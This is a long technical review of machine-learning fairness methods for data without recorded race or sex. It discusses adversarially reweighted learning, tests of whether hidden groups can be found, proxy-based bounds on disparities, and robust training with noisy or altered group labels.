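A close replication would help settle how reliable ARL's gains are. In *Reproducibility Project*, TomFrederik reimplemented the method in PyTorch to reproduce the original results and extend ARL to images of handwritten characters. The repository contains the data, the code and a notebook for rerunning most of the experiments. The journal ReScience C published 23 replications from the 2020 ML Reproducibility Challenge, but none was of ARL.

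Most of the other evidence therefore comes from researchers who compare ARL with their own methods, which they may tune more carefully. Their results do not always agree with those in the original paper. On COMPAS, Lahoti and colleagues found that ARL barely changed the overall AUC and lowered the worst group's. Luo and colleagues found that it lowered the overall AUC by eight percentage points and raised the worst group's by three. The two studies used different groups and different rules for choosing a model, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

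Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information*, compared ARL with their own method for photographs of faces, which requires other recorded attributes, such as hair colour or nose shape. The method finds the attribute across which the model's accuracy varies most, and can then add a second that is statistically independent of the first. It trains the network to keep each combination of these attributes and the outcome separate from the others, in the hope that the attributes correlate with sex or age.

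On 13,233 photographs, with results averaged over all the attributes except sex and age, overall accuracy was 84.5% with this method and 80.3% with ARL. The accuracy gap between men and women was 7.4 percentage points with this method and 9.4 with ARL, and the gap between young and older people was 5.0 points and 6.7 points, respectively. The comparison omits accuracy for the worst group, which ARL aims to improve. It also favours a method that can use dozens of extra labels, which most lenders or hospitals would not have.

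The chosen attributes were not always closely related to the protected one. For a model that recognises grey hair, the first attribute had a correlation of only 0.11 with sex, on a scale from 0 to 1. The accuracy gap between men and women still fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points, almost the same as the 3.3 points when the method was given each person's sex. Accuracy for women was already 99%, so the gap closed because the model improved for men. Better training in general may explain much of that improvement, because the attribute was so weakly correlated with sex.

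## Testing whether the groups of concern can be found in the data

ARL did not raise the worst group's AUC on COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues suspect this is partly because race is hard to infer from those records. They add in a footnote that the data probably contain demographic signals, but ones too weak to predict race well.

The reviewer who expected arrest records to reveal race also asked Lahoti and colleagues, more generally, how a developer could tell whether the groups an adversary can find include the groups of concern.

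### How well a linear model guesses race and sex

To support the explanation, Lahoti and colleagues trained a linear model to predict each protected attribute from x and y. The model predicted race correctly for 90% of people in Adult, 94% in the law-school data and 61% in COMPAS. They concluded that an adversary could find the protected groups more easily in Adult and the law-school data than in COMPAS.

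These accuracies mean little without the majority-guess rate, which is the accuracy a model would get by always guessing the most common group. If 90% of the people in a dataset are white, a model that ignores its inputs and always answers "white" is right 90% of the time. Only accuracy above that rate is evidence that the inputs reveal the attribute.

Martinez and colleagues report that the people in Adult are 85.6% white and 9.6% Black. Among these two groups, always guessing "white" is right 85.6/95.2 = 90% of the time, the same accuracy as the linear model. Always guessing "not Black" for everyone in the dataset is also right 90% of the time. In the law-school study, 1,368 of 23,086 participants were Black, so always guessing "not Black" is right 94% of the time. Among only the Black and white participants, always guessing "white" is right 93% of the time.

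For COMPAS, the benchmark depends on how the researchers coded race. The preparation code published by Google (2020) stores race as Black, white or other, but it forms the groups by separating Black people from everyone else. Its comments label everyone else "White", although about 29% of them are not, going by the shares that Martinez and colleagues report. The code also prints each group's weight, which is one divided by the group's share of the training data. The weights are 2.40 for Black men and 10.56 for Black women, which correspond to shares of 41.7% and 9.5%. Black people therefore make up 51% of the data, and the majority-guess rate is 0.51.

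If the linear model had been trained only on Black and white people, the rate would be 0.60. That restriction is less likely, because Lahoti and colleagues list 7,215 people in their COMPAS data and the complete file has 7,214, so they do not seem to have dropped anyone because of race.

| Attribute | Accuracy of the linear model | Majority-guess rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, Adult | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
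| Race, law school | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Race, COMPAS | 0.61 | 0.51 | +0.10 |
| Sex, Adult | 0.84 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| Sex, law school | 0.58 | 0.56 | +0.02 |
| Sex, COMPAS | 0.78 | 0.80 | −0.02 |

Measured this way, race is easier to predict in COMPAS than in the other two datasets, whereas the explanation requires it to be harder. The reviewer's intuition was at least partly right. In the training data Google prepared, 55% of Black people and 42% of everyone else have a new arrest on record. Guessing "Black" for everyone with a new arrest and "not Black" for everyone without one is right 57% of the time. Age, prior offences and the current charge would account for the remaining four points.

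The strongest signal in the table is for sex on Adult, where the data include relationship status, which records many people as husbands or wives. That strong signal fits ARL's results, because most of its gain on Adult went to women. The law-school result does not fit, because ARL also raised the worst group's AUC there even though the linear model beat the majority guess by no more than two points for either attribute.

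On COMPAS, the model predicted sex slightly less accurately than always guessing "male" would have. The inputs include hundreds of charge descriptions, many of them rare, so a linear model trained on about 5,000 people may have learned chance patterns.

### What accuracy leaves out

A group may still be possible to find in the data when a classifier predicts membership no more accurately than always guessing the majority. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people belong to a minority, and 80 of them live in a district with 200 residents. Minority members make up 40% of the district, so the most accurate guess for every resident is still "majority", and the best possible accuracy is 90%, the same as guessing "majority" for everyone. But an adversary that gives extra weight to the district, a fifth of the population, reaches 80% of the minority.

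AUC detects this pattern. For a rule that selects some people and not others, it equals

(1 + share of members selected − share of non-members selected) / 2.

The district contains 80% of the minority and 120 of the 900 other people, or 13%, so the AUC is 0.83. A rule unrelated to the group would score 0.5. Lahoti and colleagues judge their prediction models by AUC because a trivial model can achieve high accuracy when one outcome is rare. The same reasoning applies to rare groups, but their paper reports only accuracy for race and sex.

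AUC can be misleadingly high when the group is very small. Suppose a group has 100 members in a population of 10,000, and a rule selects 80 of them and 990 other people. The AUC is 0.85, higher than for the district, but only 7.5% of the selected people belong to the group. Training would put most of the extra weight on people outside the group. One reviewer of the paper by Lahoti and colleagues made a similar point about its main results and suggested precision-recall curves for very unbalanced data. Recall is the share of a group's members that the rule selects, and precision is the share of selected people who are members.

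A useful test reports the AUC together with recall and precision at one or two realistic cutoffs, such as the top 10% and 20% of people by predicted membership. It requires a sample of people whose attribute is known, some of whom the developer uses only for scoring. It should score combinations such as Black women separately, because a model that predicts race and sex moderately well may still be poor at finding a particular combination.

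The predictor should have the same form and inputs as the adversary. For ARL as Lahoti and colleagues ran it, that means a linear function of x and y. The developer should also run the test with x alone. In the earlier lending example, 40% of the unrecorded group and 20% of other applicants default, so y alone predicts membership with an AUC of 0.6. However, x contains no information about membership, which is why ARL barely reduced the group's loss.

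The scoring sample must also include enough members of the group. If 100 of 1,000 people in the sample are members, the AUC of a useless predictor has a standard error of 0.03, so a result below about 0.56 could be due to chance. With only 20 members, the standard error is 0.065, and a result below about 0.63 could be due to chance.

### Telling the adversary who belongs to each group

If ARL fails on COMPAS because the adversary cannot identify racial groups, giving the adversary race and sex as inputs should solve the problem. Lahoti and colleagues tested this on all three datasets by varying the adversary's inputs while giving the learner only x. The table shows the AUC for the worst group and, for Adult, the AUC for Black women, the smallest group.

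| Adversary's inputs | Adult: worst group | Adult: Black women | Law school: worst group | COMPAS: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.867 | 0.875 | 0.790 | 0.674 |
| Race and sex | 0.875 | 0.879 | 0.799 | 0.675 |
| Race, sex and y | 0.882 | 0.907 | 0.801 | 0.681 |
| Race, sex, x and y | 0.881 | 0.932 | 0.808 | 0.673 |
| x and y (standard ARL) | 0.881 | 0.942 | 0.798 | 0.658 |

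On COMPAS, training with adversaries that could see race and sex gave AUCs of 0.673 to 0.681, at most 0.007 above the 0.674 from ordinary training. Weighting people by their known group, which involves no adversary, gave about the same result. Hidden group membership therefore cannot be the main reason for the lack of improvement. It may explain why standard ARL did worse than ordinary training, because adding race and sex to the adversary's inputs raised the AUC from 0.658 to 0.673.

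Even that difference is uncertain. DRO's worst group on COMPAS was the one labelled white women, about 10% of the data, or some 220 people in the test set. If ARL's worst group was the same, ARL's AUC on it has a sampling error of about 0.04. The error in the difference between the two models is smaller because they were tested on the same people, but a gap of 0.015 could still be due to chance.

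Another possible cause is that ARL's adversary targets high cross-entropy, while the table reports AUC. In the training data prepared by Google, 36% of the women labelled white have a new arrest on record, compared with 41% to 58% in the other three groups. A model that predicted each group's rate for all its members would have an average cross-entropy of 0.653 for these women and 0.678 to 0.685 for the others. An adversary given race and sex may therefore not target these women, even if the model's AUC is lowest for them.

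Predictions on COMPAS may also have little room to improve for any group. Extra weight helps a group only if the learner can then predict its outcomes better, and no method tested by Li and colleagues predicted reoffending correctly for more than two thirds of people. Martinez and colleagues likewise suggest that noise in these data kept their models close to uniform guessing.

The Adult results raise a different doubt about whether ARL needs to identify groups. An adversary given only race and sex raised the AUC for Black women from 0.875 to 0.879. Standard ARL, whose adversary was given neither, raised it to 0.942. Lahoti and colleagues explain that an adversary without the outcome label y must give everyone in a group the same weight, so it cannot correct for the small number of high earners among women. Finding the group was therefore not enough to produce a large gain for Black women,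 and apparently not necessary. ARL's gain depended mainly on separating people by outcome and features.

The face-photograph experiments by Majumdar and colleagues support the same conclusion, since they narrowed the gap between men and women using an attribute only weakly correlated with sex. An improvement in a group's results therefore does not show that the method found the group.

### Why x and y alone cannot settle the question

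Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that a task closely related to finding hidden groups from x and y alone is impossible without further information or assumptions. They study data collected in several environments, such as different hospitals or years, with no record of which environment each case came from.

They aim to make predictions only from invariant features, which they define as the direct causes of the outcome. The relationship between these features and the outcome stays the same in every environment. A spurious feature may predict the outcome well in the training data, but its relationship to the outcome can change in other environments.

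In their example, the model must predict a label of 0 or 1 from the shape and colour of a handwritten digit. Shape and colour both match the label in 63.75% of cases, only shape does in 11.25%, only colour does in 21.25%, and neither does in 3.75%. Two different processes could have produced these data:

- The label depends on shape and matches it 75% of the time everywhere. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
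- The label depends on colour and matches it 85% of the time everywhere. Shape matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

If the two environments are equally common, both processes produce the same mixture. For example, shape and colour both match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of cases under either process. A learning method given only the mixture cannot distinguish the two processes, so it will rely on the wrong feature under at least one of them. Lin and colleagues' theorem shows that for any such mixture in which the spurious features play a part, another process produces the same data but has different invariant features.

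They also tested the argument on images. In the test images, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time, so a model that relied on it did badly.

| Method | Environments known in training | Accuracy when shape is invariant | Accuracy when colour is invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
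| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Learning from failures, like ARL, gives more weight to examples that a simpler model gets wrong. Environment inference uses an ordinary model to guess the environments, then looks for features that work in all of them. Each method did well only when its built-in assumption matched the data. Environment inference, for example, assumes that the ordinary model relies heavily on the spurious feature. A developer who tested it only on the version where shape was invariant would have thought it had solved the problem.

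The theorem is about causes and environments, and protected groups need not correspond to either. The basic difficulty is easier to see with protected groups. The earlier model makes 85 errors among 1,000 people. Suppose that in one town, the unrecorded minority of 100 includes 40 of the people it misjudged. In another town with identical records of x and y, the minority includes only eight of the misjudged people. Any adversary given only x and y selects the same people in both towns, so its output cannot reveal which town it is in.

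The data do not include people's ethnicity, so a faster search would not help. Testing whether the adversary can find a particular ethnic group requires knowing some people's ethnicity, or assuming how ethnicity relates to the records.

Lin and colleagues propose a third source of information, an additional variable z that is related to the hidden environments. It might be the date of a record or the location of a satellite image. Their adversary can assign people to environments only on the basis of z. For each proposed division, the method trains one shared predictor and a separate predictor for each environment. The penalty is

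(loss of the shared predictor) − (loss of the separate predictors),

added up over the environments. The adversary chooses the division with the largest penalty, and the learner looks for features that keep the total of the overall loss and the penalty small.

Suppose z reveals the two environments in the example where the label depends on shape. A predictor based on shape needs no adjustment, because shape is right 75% of the time in both, so the penalty is zero. For colour, the shared predictor gives the matching label a probability of 85%, while the separate predictors give it 80% and 90%. The penalty is the difference in average cross-entropy, about 0.010. Colour has a much lower overall loss than shape, 0.423 against 0.562, so the developer has to multiply the penalty by a large factor before training will prefer shape.

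Lin and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions on z for the method to succeed in the setting they study. A lender could use branch or application date as z. This would help an unrecorded minority only if its share differed between branches or dates, which the lender cannot check without some attribute labels.

### Groups with no usable trace in the records

The simplest reason for failure is that x and y contain no information about the protected attribute. In that case, every predictor of the attribute will have an AUC near 0.5, including flexible ones such as large decision forests. If only one kind of model fails, that is weak evidence, but if several kinds fail on a large sample, changing the adversary is unlikely to help, and the developer needs different features or the attribute itself.

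If a linear predictor has a low AUC and a flexible one has a high AUC, the data contain a trace of the group, but the adversary's class of functions can't capture it. Suppose a group consists of young homeowners and older renters, and the four combinations of age and housing are equally common. Half of the people in each age category and half in each housing category then belong to the group. No weighted sum of age and housing can separate the group from everyone else, but a two-level decision tree can do so perfectly. The developer can add "young homeowner" and "older renter" to the adversary's inputs, or allow a richer class and accept a higher risk of fitting outliers.

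The hospital records in MIMIC-III may be a case of this kind. Luo and colleagues plotted white, Black and Hispanic patients by their input features and by the last-layer gradients that their method uses. They report that the three groups were almost impossible to separate in the plot of input features, but that patients in the smallest group lay close together in the plot of gradients.

Gradients add no information to x and y, so the cluster would mean that race is hard to see in the raw inputs but easier after the learner has transformed them. A plot alone cannot establish how much easier, and Luo and colleagues give no AUC or accuracy for predicting race from either representation. Patients from one group can also lie close together in a plot and still be mixed with members of other groups.

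Their other results suggest that gradients have a small practical benefit. Removing them from the method lowered the worst group's accuracy on MIMIC-III only from 20.5% to 20.3%. If gradients had made a previously invisible group easy to find, and that group had needed help, removing them should have lowered accuracy more. A direct comparison would be to train the same simple predictor of race on the inputs plus the outcome, and then on the gradients, and report both AUCs on patients left out of training.

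The same comparison is useful for models that take text or photographs as input. A linear function of individual pixels may predict sex poorly even when a linear function of a network's internal features predicts it well. The test should use whichever representation the adversary will receive.

### Errors that do not follow the group

An adversary searches for high losses, so it will miss a group with ordinary losses even if the group is easy to identify. To check for this, a developer can compare the group's share of the highest-loss people with its share of the population. For ARL, the developer can use the group's share of the total weight instead of its share of the highest-loss people.

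In results from Martinez and colleagues, how closely the worst-served group matched a racial group varied between datasets. In their law-school data, 16% of students were not white, but they made up 28% of the worst-served group when the size floor was 15%, so high loss was a useful guide to race. In MIMIC-III, where the task was to predict deaths from the words in clinical notes, Black patients made up 8.6% of the data and 8.5% of the worst-served group at a floor of 40%. The shares of the other racial groups also hardly changed. Patients who died made up 11.5% of the data but 26% of the worst-served group, so the adversary was selecting by outcome.

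In that hospital dataset, a perfect predictor of race would have made little difference to an adversary that searches for high losses. Equal average losses across races suggest that the model does not serve one race much worse than another, but it might still overestimate the risk of death for one group and underestimate it for another by similar amounts. The developer should therefore compare the groups' false positives and false negatives separately, or compare each group's average prediction with its observed death rate.

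### Groups with too few members

A group can leave a clear trace in the data and still be too small for the adversary to learn. The COMPAS training data covers about 5,000 people, but the weights Google published imply that only 187 of them are women labelled white who have a new arrest on record. The features include hundreds of charge descriptions, so many will occur once or never in a group that small. A linear adversary can then overfit to one person's unusual charge.

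If the adversary has not found a real pattern, it gives high weights to different kinds of people when the developer trains it on different random halves of the data. A real pattern should produce similar weights for the same people whichever half the adversary learned from. This check requires no attribute labels, but the developer needs labels to find out whether a stable pattern corresponds to the group of concern.

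ARL can also put too much weight on a small group that the adversary identifies perfectly, because it sets no minimum group size. An adversary that isolated 1% of the population would give that group about half the total weight. In a training set of 5,000, the group would be only 50 people, and a flexible learner could memorise them.

### Outcomes recorded wrongly for the group

On COMPAS, y records whether police arrested someone again, not whether the person committed another offence. Suppose 30% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in the first group and 50% in the second. The recorded rates are then 24% and 15%. A model that correctly predicted 30% for everyone would appear to overestimate the risk by 6 percentage points in the first group and 15 in the second.

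Training against these records would push the predictions towards 24% and 15%. The heavily policed group would appear 60% more likely to reoffend, although the true rates are equal. Once the predictions matched the records, the adversary would find nothing left to correct. Identifying the groups better would make this worse, because the learner could reproduce the difference in policing more exactly.

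A difference in recorded rates between groups is a reason to investigate, but it could reflect a real difference in behaviour rather than biased recording. The test therefore needs a second source for the outcome that does not depend on the decisions behind the original records. For example, a hospital could have specialists re-examine a random sample of patients from each group without seeing the original diagnosis. A comparable source for crime is much harder to find.

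Lahoti and colleagues' other explanation for the COMPAS result is that the recorded outcomes (y) contain errors. This is plausible if the errors are random, but outcomes biased by race would make race easier to infer from y, which fits poorly with the claim that race is hard to find in these data.

### Models with no training errors left to find

A large neural network can fit its training data almost perfectly, including cases it has only memorised. Suppose its loss is 0.001 for everyone in the training data, but on new cases it errs on 5% of the majority and 40% of the minority. An adversary that uses only the training losses cannot distinguish the groups. Even if it gives the minority a weight of 5, their weighted loss is only 0.005, so the learner barely changes.

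Lin and colleagues report a similar difficulty with invariant risk minimisation, which is given the environments in advance. Researchers found it less effective with large neural networks, and follow-up work attributed this largely to overfitting. Supplying the groups therefore does not prevent this failure. The learner in the original ARL experiments had only two small hidden layers, so those results do not show how the method would behave with a network that can memorise the whole training set.

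An overfitted model has a training loss close to zero in every region but a much higher loss on new cases. To see the errors that training hides, a developer can divide the data into five parts, train on four and record the losses on the fifth, then repeat this until everyone has a loss from a model that did not train on them. If a simple function of x and y predicts these held-out losses, an adversary can use the pattern. If the held-out losses show such a pattern but the training losses show none, the model has overfitted. The developer can then stop training earlier, restrict the network's size or give the adversary losses from held-out people. Lin and colleagues cite two remedies proposed for invariant risk minimisation: limiting the number of active parameters and reweighting the training examples.

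## Using guessed or partly wrong attribute values

Many organisations without reliable records of race or sex have partial or error-prone information. They can guess race from surnames and addresses, they have survey answers that some people falsified, or they know the true value for a few hundred people out of many thousands. The developer can then name the groups of concern, so the adversary no longer has to search for them and chooses only among the possible true memberships that fit what the developer knows. This can make the worst case much less pessimistic than a size floor does, provided the developer knows how often the recorded values are wrong.

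### Measuring a disparity through a proxy

The best-known proxy for race in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses census data to estimate the probability that someone with a given surname and address belongs to each racial group. Kallus and colleagues report that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it in a case over car loans that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank. Mortgage data do record race, and Kallus and colleagues cite two studies of such data in which guessed race tended to overstate the real disparity. The estimated disparity also depends heavily on the probability threshold the analyst uses to assign someone to a group.

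Better probabilities would not solve the problem, because the auditor still has no dataset that contains both decisions and race for the same people. Kallus and colleagues prove that the gap in approval rates is then not statistically identifiable, however many records there are, if race and decisions both vary among applicants with the same proxy value, as they do in almost every postcode.

The data do limit the gap. In one postcode, let q be the share of applicants whom the lender approves and s the share who belong to group a. The share who are both approved and in group a is then

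at least max(0, q + s − 1) and at most min(q, s).

Dividing by s gives the range for the group's approval rate. With q and s both at one half, as in the earlier ZIP code example, the rate can be anything from 0 to 100%. If the lender still approves half the applicants but 95% of all applicants belong to group a, the joint share for group a is between 0.45 and 0.5, and its approval rate is between 47.4% and 52.6%. For the other 5%, the joint share is between 0 and 0.05, and the rate can be anything from 0 to 100%. Guessing "group a" for everyone in this ZIP code is right 95% of the time but doesn't narrow the range for the minority's approval rate.

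Adding up the lowest and highest joint shares over all postcodes gives the range for the whole population, which is narrow if the groups mostly live in different postcodes. Suppose two postcodes have equally many applicants. Group a makes up 95% of applicants in the first, where the lender approves 80%, and 5% in the second, where it approves 40%. Approved members of group a make up 75% to 80% of applicants in the first postcode and 0 to 5% in the second, so the group's overall approval rate is between 75% and 85%. The rate for everyone else is between 35% and 45%. Since one group's rate is highest when the other's is lowest, the gap is between 30 and 50 percentage points, and the auditor can report a large disparity without knowing anyone's group.

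An auditor who wants a single figure has to add an assumption, for example that the lender treats the two groups alike within each postcode. Under that assumption, the gap in this example is exactly 36 points. But the assumption rules out discrimination within a postcode, which may be what the auditor is looking for.

Kallus and colleagues tried the bounds on 14,903 US mortgage applications, using county, income or both as proxies for race. Every range contained the true gap but was wide and included zero. Sampling error added little to the width, so more applications would hardly have narrowed the ranges. Adding income to county hardly narrowed them either. They then assumed that the link between race and approval changes only gradually with income. This narrowed the range for income enough to show that lenders approved white applicants about as often as Black applicants or more often, but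 not how much more often.

A second test, on 4,891 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, had much better proxies. It checked whether a model that recommended a high or low dose recognised patients who needed a high dose equally well in every racial group. The proxies were genetic variants related both to race and to the dose a patient needs. With them, the data showed that the model recognised Asian patients who needed a high dose less often than other patients who needed one. The comparison between Black and white patients remained unclear, even with current medications added to the proxies.

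### When a weak proxy is better than none

A developer may want to correct a disparity without measuring it exactly. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) studies a common correction for a finished yes-or-no classifier and two groups. The method chooses a probability of answering "yes" for each combination of group and original answer, so that the groups have equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates with as few errors as possible. The paper assumes that the developer calculates these probabilities from records in which some attribute values are wrong, but knows each person's true group when making a decision.

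They prove that the correction cannot widen the gap in either rate if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same outcome and the same true group, errors in the attribute must be unrelated to the classifier's prediction. Second, for each outcome, the error rates for the two groups must add up to no more than 100%, with neither group entirely mislabelled. A proxy that mislabels 30% of one group and 60% of the other meets this second condition, as does a coin toss, whose error rates add up to exactly 100%.

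Under these conditions, wrong values make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose the two groups are equally large and a random 20% of the values in each are wrong. Each recorded group then consists of 80% true members and 20% members of the other group, so a real gap of 10 percentage points looks like 6. A correction based on the recorded groups is therefore too small, but in the right direction.

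Real proxies are more likely to break the first condition, because the data that predict race often predict the decision too. Suppose an analyst counts everyone in one district as a minority member and everyone elsewhere as a majority member:

| | Minority applicants | Majority applicants | Approval rate for both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| District counted as minority | 300 | 200 | 40% |
| Elsewhere | 200 | 300 | 60% |

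The lender approves 48% of the minority and 52% of the majority, a gap of 4 points, but the gap measured with the proxy is 20 points. If the developer raised the true minority's approval rate by 10 points and lowered the majority's by 10, the minority would end up 16 points ahead. Awasthi and colleagues construct cases in which, after a moderate breach of the first condition or a tiny breach of the second, the correction leaves a larger gap than making no correction.

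They consider the first condition plausible if the developer guesses race from surnames and the classifier predicts repayment from income. Nobody can confirm it without having both the true attribute and the prediction for some of the same people.

### Training for every plausible set of true groups

*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) does not need the first condition, because it trains for the worst case. It also differs from minimax fairness in that it minimises the average loss subject to a limit for each group, such as a true-positive rate no more than five percentage points below the overall rate.

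A model can meet the limit on the recorded groups and still violate it on the real ones. Suppose a group has 100 members, and the records list 100 people, of whom 90 really belong. If the model accepts 50 of the people listed, it may accept only 40 of the real members, since the 50 could include all ten outsiders and the model could reject all ten missing members. True-positive rates can be even further off because they count only people with a positive outcome. If only 20 of the 100 people listed have one, the ten outsiders could be half of them.

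Wang and colleagues measure the mismatch by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between two distributions. If the recorded group is as large as the real one, this distance is at most the fraction of real members who are recorded in other groups, or 10% in the example.

Their first method surrounds each recorded group with a set of distributions no further away than this. The adversary picks the distribution in the set that is worst for the group, and the model has to meet the limit even then. This is distributionally robust optimisation again, but with a separate set for each group instead of one set around the whole population. For each group, the developer needs an upper bound on the fraction of its members who are recorded in the wrong group.

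The second method, soft group assignments, needs a table of error rates showing what share of the people with each recorded value belong to each true group. The developer can estimate this table from a small separate sample with both recorded and true values, even if the sample contains no features or outcomes. The method gives each person a weight for every true group, representing the probability that they belong to it. The adversary chooses these weights, which may depend on the recorded value, the outcome y and the model's answer. Within each recorded group, the weights must average to the figures in the table. In effect, the method recalculates bounds like those of Kallus and colleagues every time the model changes.

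The table can make the worst case less severe. Suppose two recorded groups have 100 people each, 20 people in each really belong to the other group, and the model accepts 50 people in the first group and 90 in the second. Under the first method, the adversary can replace 20 accepted people in the first group with 20 rejected ones, which lowers that group's acceptance rate to 30%. Under the second method, the adversary must take the 20 replacements from the second recorded group, where the model rejected only ten people. The model therefore accepted at least ten of the replacements, so the first group's acceptance rate can't fall below 40%.

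The recorded groups can use different categories from the true groups. For example, Wang and colleagues suggest that country of residence could stand in for the language people speak at home, as long as the table connects the two.

In practice, training with soft assignments repeats three steps. It uses a linear program to find the worst weights for the current model, adjusts the model slightly to reduce its loss and its violations under those weights, and raises the penalty for any limit the model still violates. A slower version, which outputs a random mixture of models, provably comes close to the best solution. That version requires exact solutions to problems that may be intractable, so the experiments use the practical version, which has no such guarantee.

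The experiments used the Adult income data, divided into three racial groups, and data on 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, divided into three groups by education. A random 10% to 50% of people had their recorded group replaced with another. The table shows test error rates averaged over ten random splits.

| Wrong values | Adult: total variation | Adult: soft assignments | Credit: total variation | Credit: soft assignments |
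|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.2% | 14.8% | 20.6% | 18.2% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 15.7% | 20.9% | 18.2% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 21.2% | 19.8% |
| 40% | 20.9% | 18.8% | 21.0% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 21.9% | 21.8% | 21.1% | 21.1% |

Training with the true groups met the limits, with error rates of 14.6% on Adult and 18.0% on the credit data, about the same as without limits. Training on the wrong values as if they were correct also kept the error rate low, but it violated the limits for the true groups by more as the share of wrong values rose. The robust methods met the limits on average in 16 of the 20 combinations in the table and missed them by at most 0.4 percentage points in the other four.

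Soft assignments are worth using on Adult when up to 30% of the values are wrong, since they add little more than one percentage point of error. With half the values wrong, both methods are close to useless. A model that predicts a low income for everyone in Adult has an error rate of 24% and a true-positive rate of zero for every group. The robust models get closer to this solution as their information about the groups gets worse. The ordinary model on Adult exceeded the five-point limit by only 2.3 points, so there was also little for the robust models to correct.

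These tests favor the methods because the errors were random and their rate was known. If a developer assumes that 10% of the values are wrong when 30% are, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Values that someone has altered

People may lie about their group to gain an advantage, and software that guesses it from photographs may make the same mistake about many similar people. A separate sample may not reveal how common such errors are. *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2021) therefore assumes only that at most a share η of the recorded values is wrong. It models the errors as changes made by an adversary that sees the whole training set, knows how the learner works, and can change anyone's recorded attribute, up to that share.

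They measure fairness as the lowest group's acceptance rate divided by the highest group's, which must be at least τ. Suppose a model accepts 20 of 100 minority members and 450 of 900 others, so the ratio is 20% to 50%, or 0.4. By changing 5% of the attribute values, the adversary can move 50 rejected minority members into the majority. The model now seems to accept 20 of 50 minority members and 450 of 950 others. The ratio appears to be 0.84, which would pass if τ were 0.8.

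The adversary succeeds here because the model accepts so few minority members that moving 50 people greatly changes the group's acceptance rate. Celis and colleagues exclude such models. Their method minimises errors on the altered data subject to two constraints. The ratio must reach a threshold somewhat looser than τ, and the accepted members of each group must make up at least about λ − η of the population. The developer sets λ as a lower bound on that share under the best model that meets the fairness threshold. For example, if every group makes up at least 20% of the population and that model accepts at least half of each group, λ can be 0.1.

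With enough data and η below λ/2, the resulting model's error rate is at most about 2η higher than the best fair model's, and its true ratio is at least about

τ − 8ητ / (λ − 2η).

For τ = 0.8 and λ = 0.1, this guarantees a ratio of 0.73 if one value in a thousand is wrong. If one in a hundred is wrong, the guaranteed ratio is zero, so fairness is no longer guaranteed. The accuracy guarantee is still useful, since it limits the extra error to two percentage points.

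Celis and colleagues also prove limits on what any method can achieve. For reasonably rich classes of models, such as decision trees, no method can guarantee an error rate within η of the best fair model's. A method that guarantees a ratio within roughly η/(20λ) of the target cannot also guarantee less than five percentage points of extra error. For the figures above, with one value in a hundred wrong, η/(20λ) is 0.005, so these limits don't rule out a much better fairness guarantee than the current one.

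Without a lower bound λ, no method can guarantee both a ratio above 0.5 for a target of 0.8 and an error rate less than 50 percentage points above the best fair model's, however small η is. The proof constructs several populations that no single model can serve well all at once. The adversary can make these populations look identical by changing a few attribute values, so the learner cannot tell which one it has, as with the two processes behind the handwritten digits.

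In tests, the method did better than its guarantee suggests. On simulated data with 5% of the values altered, a competing method designed for random errors lost a fifth of its accuracy, while the new method stayed above 99% with a ratio of 0.8. Another test used 6,172 COMPAS records, with sex as the attribute and 3.5% of its values altered in one of two ways. Ordinary training had 67% accuracy and a ratio of 0.80 in both cases. The new method raised the ratio to 0.92 in the first case and 0.91 in the second, but lowered accuracy to 60% and 61%. One competitor reached a ratio of 0.97 in the second case, with 57% accuracy. The adversaries in these tests followed fixed recipes, so the results do not show how the method would perform against the worst possible changes.

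### When most values are missing

Some developers have correct attribute values for only a few people, and assuming those people represent the population perfectly is risky. In a sample of 100 people from the Adult dataset, about 33 are women. If the model predicts a high income for a quarter of each sex, the measured gap between the sexes has a standard error of about nine percentage points. A model can therefore meet a strict limit on the gap in the sample and far exceed it in the population.

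Shah, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness with Uncertainty in Sensitive Attributes*, build an uncertainty set from the sample itself. Their algorithm, Bootstrap-S, draws S random subsamples with replacement from the people whose attribute is known, and the model must meet the fairness limit in every subsample as well as in the full sample. Each subsample represents another way the population might look, so a model that meets the limit in one sample only by chance is likely to fail in some of the others.

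Experiments tested this with five subsamples, with 100 known values of sex on Adult and only ten on a dataset of medical expenses. In most cases, the gaps between groups were about as small as when all the true values were used. Training on the sample alone could not reduce the gaps as far.

A strict guarantee exists only for a related method, which assumes all the variables follow a joint normal distribution. The developer estimates how the attribute relates to the features, calculates how far off that estimate could be, and requires the limit to hold for every relationship within that margin. In some cases, this protection does not reduce accuracy. Income, arrests and most other data in this field are not normally distributed. Five subsamples also cannot represent every population that fits the sample, and Shah and colleagues assume that values are missing at random.

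The assumption that group labels are missing at random fails if members of one group have more reason to withhold theirs. Suppose two groups have 500 members each, and 80% of the first but only 20% of the second state their group. Of the 500 people who answer, 100 belong to the second group. A method that assumes random gaps, and has no features that reveal membership, will also assign 100 of the 500 people who did not answer to the second group, when 400 of them belong to it.

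*Fairness Risks for Group-Conditionally Missing Demographics* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) treats "not stated" as an answer and estimates how often each group gives it. The model learns these rates together with the outcome and each person's probable group. It doesn't round the group probabilities, so someone who is 60% likely to be a woman is counted as a woman with a weight of 0.6 when the method measures the gap between groups.

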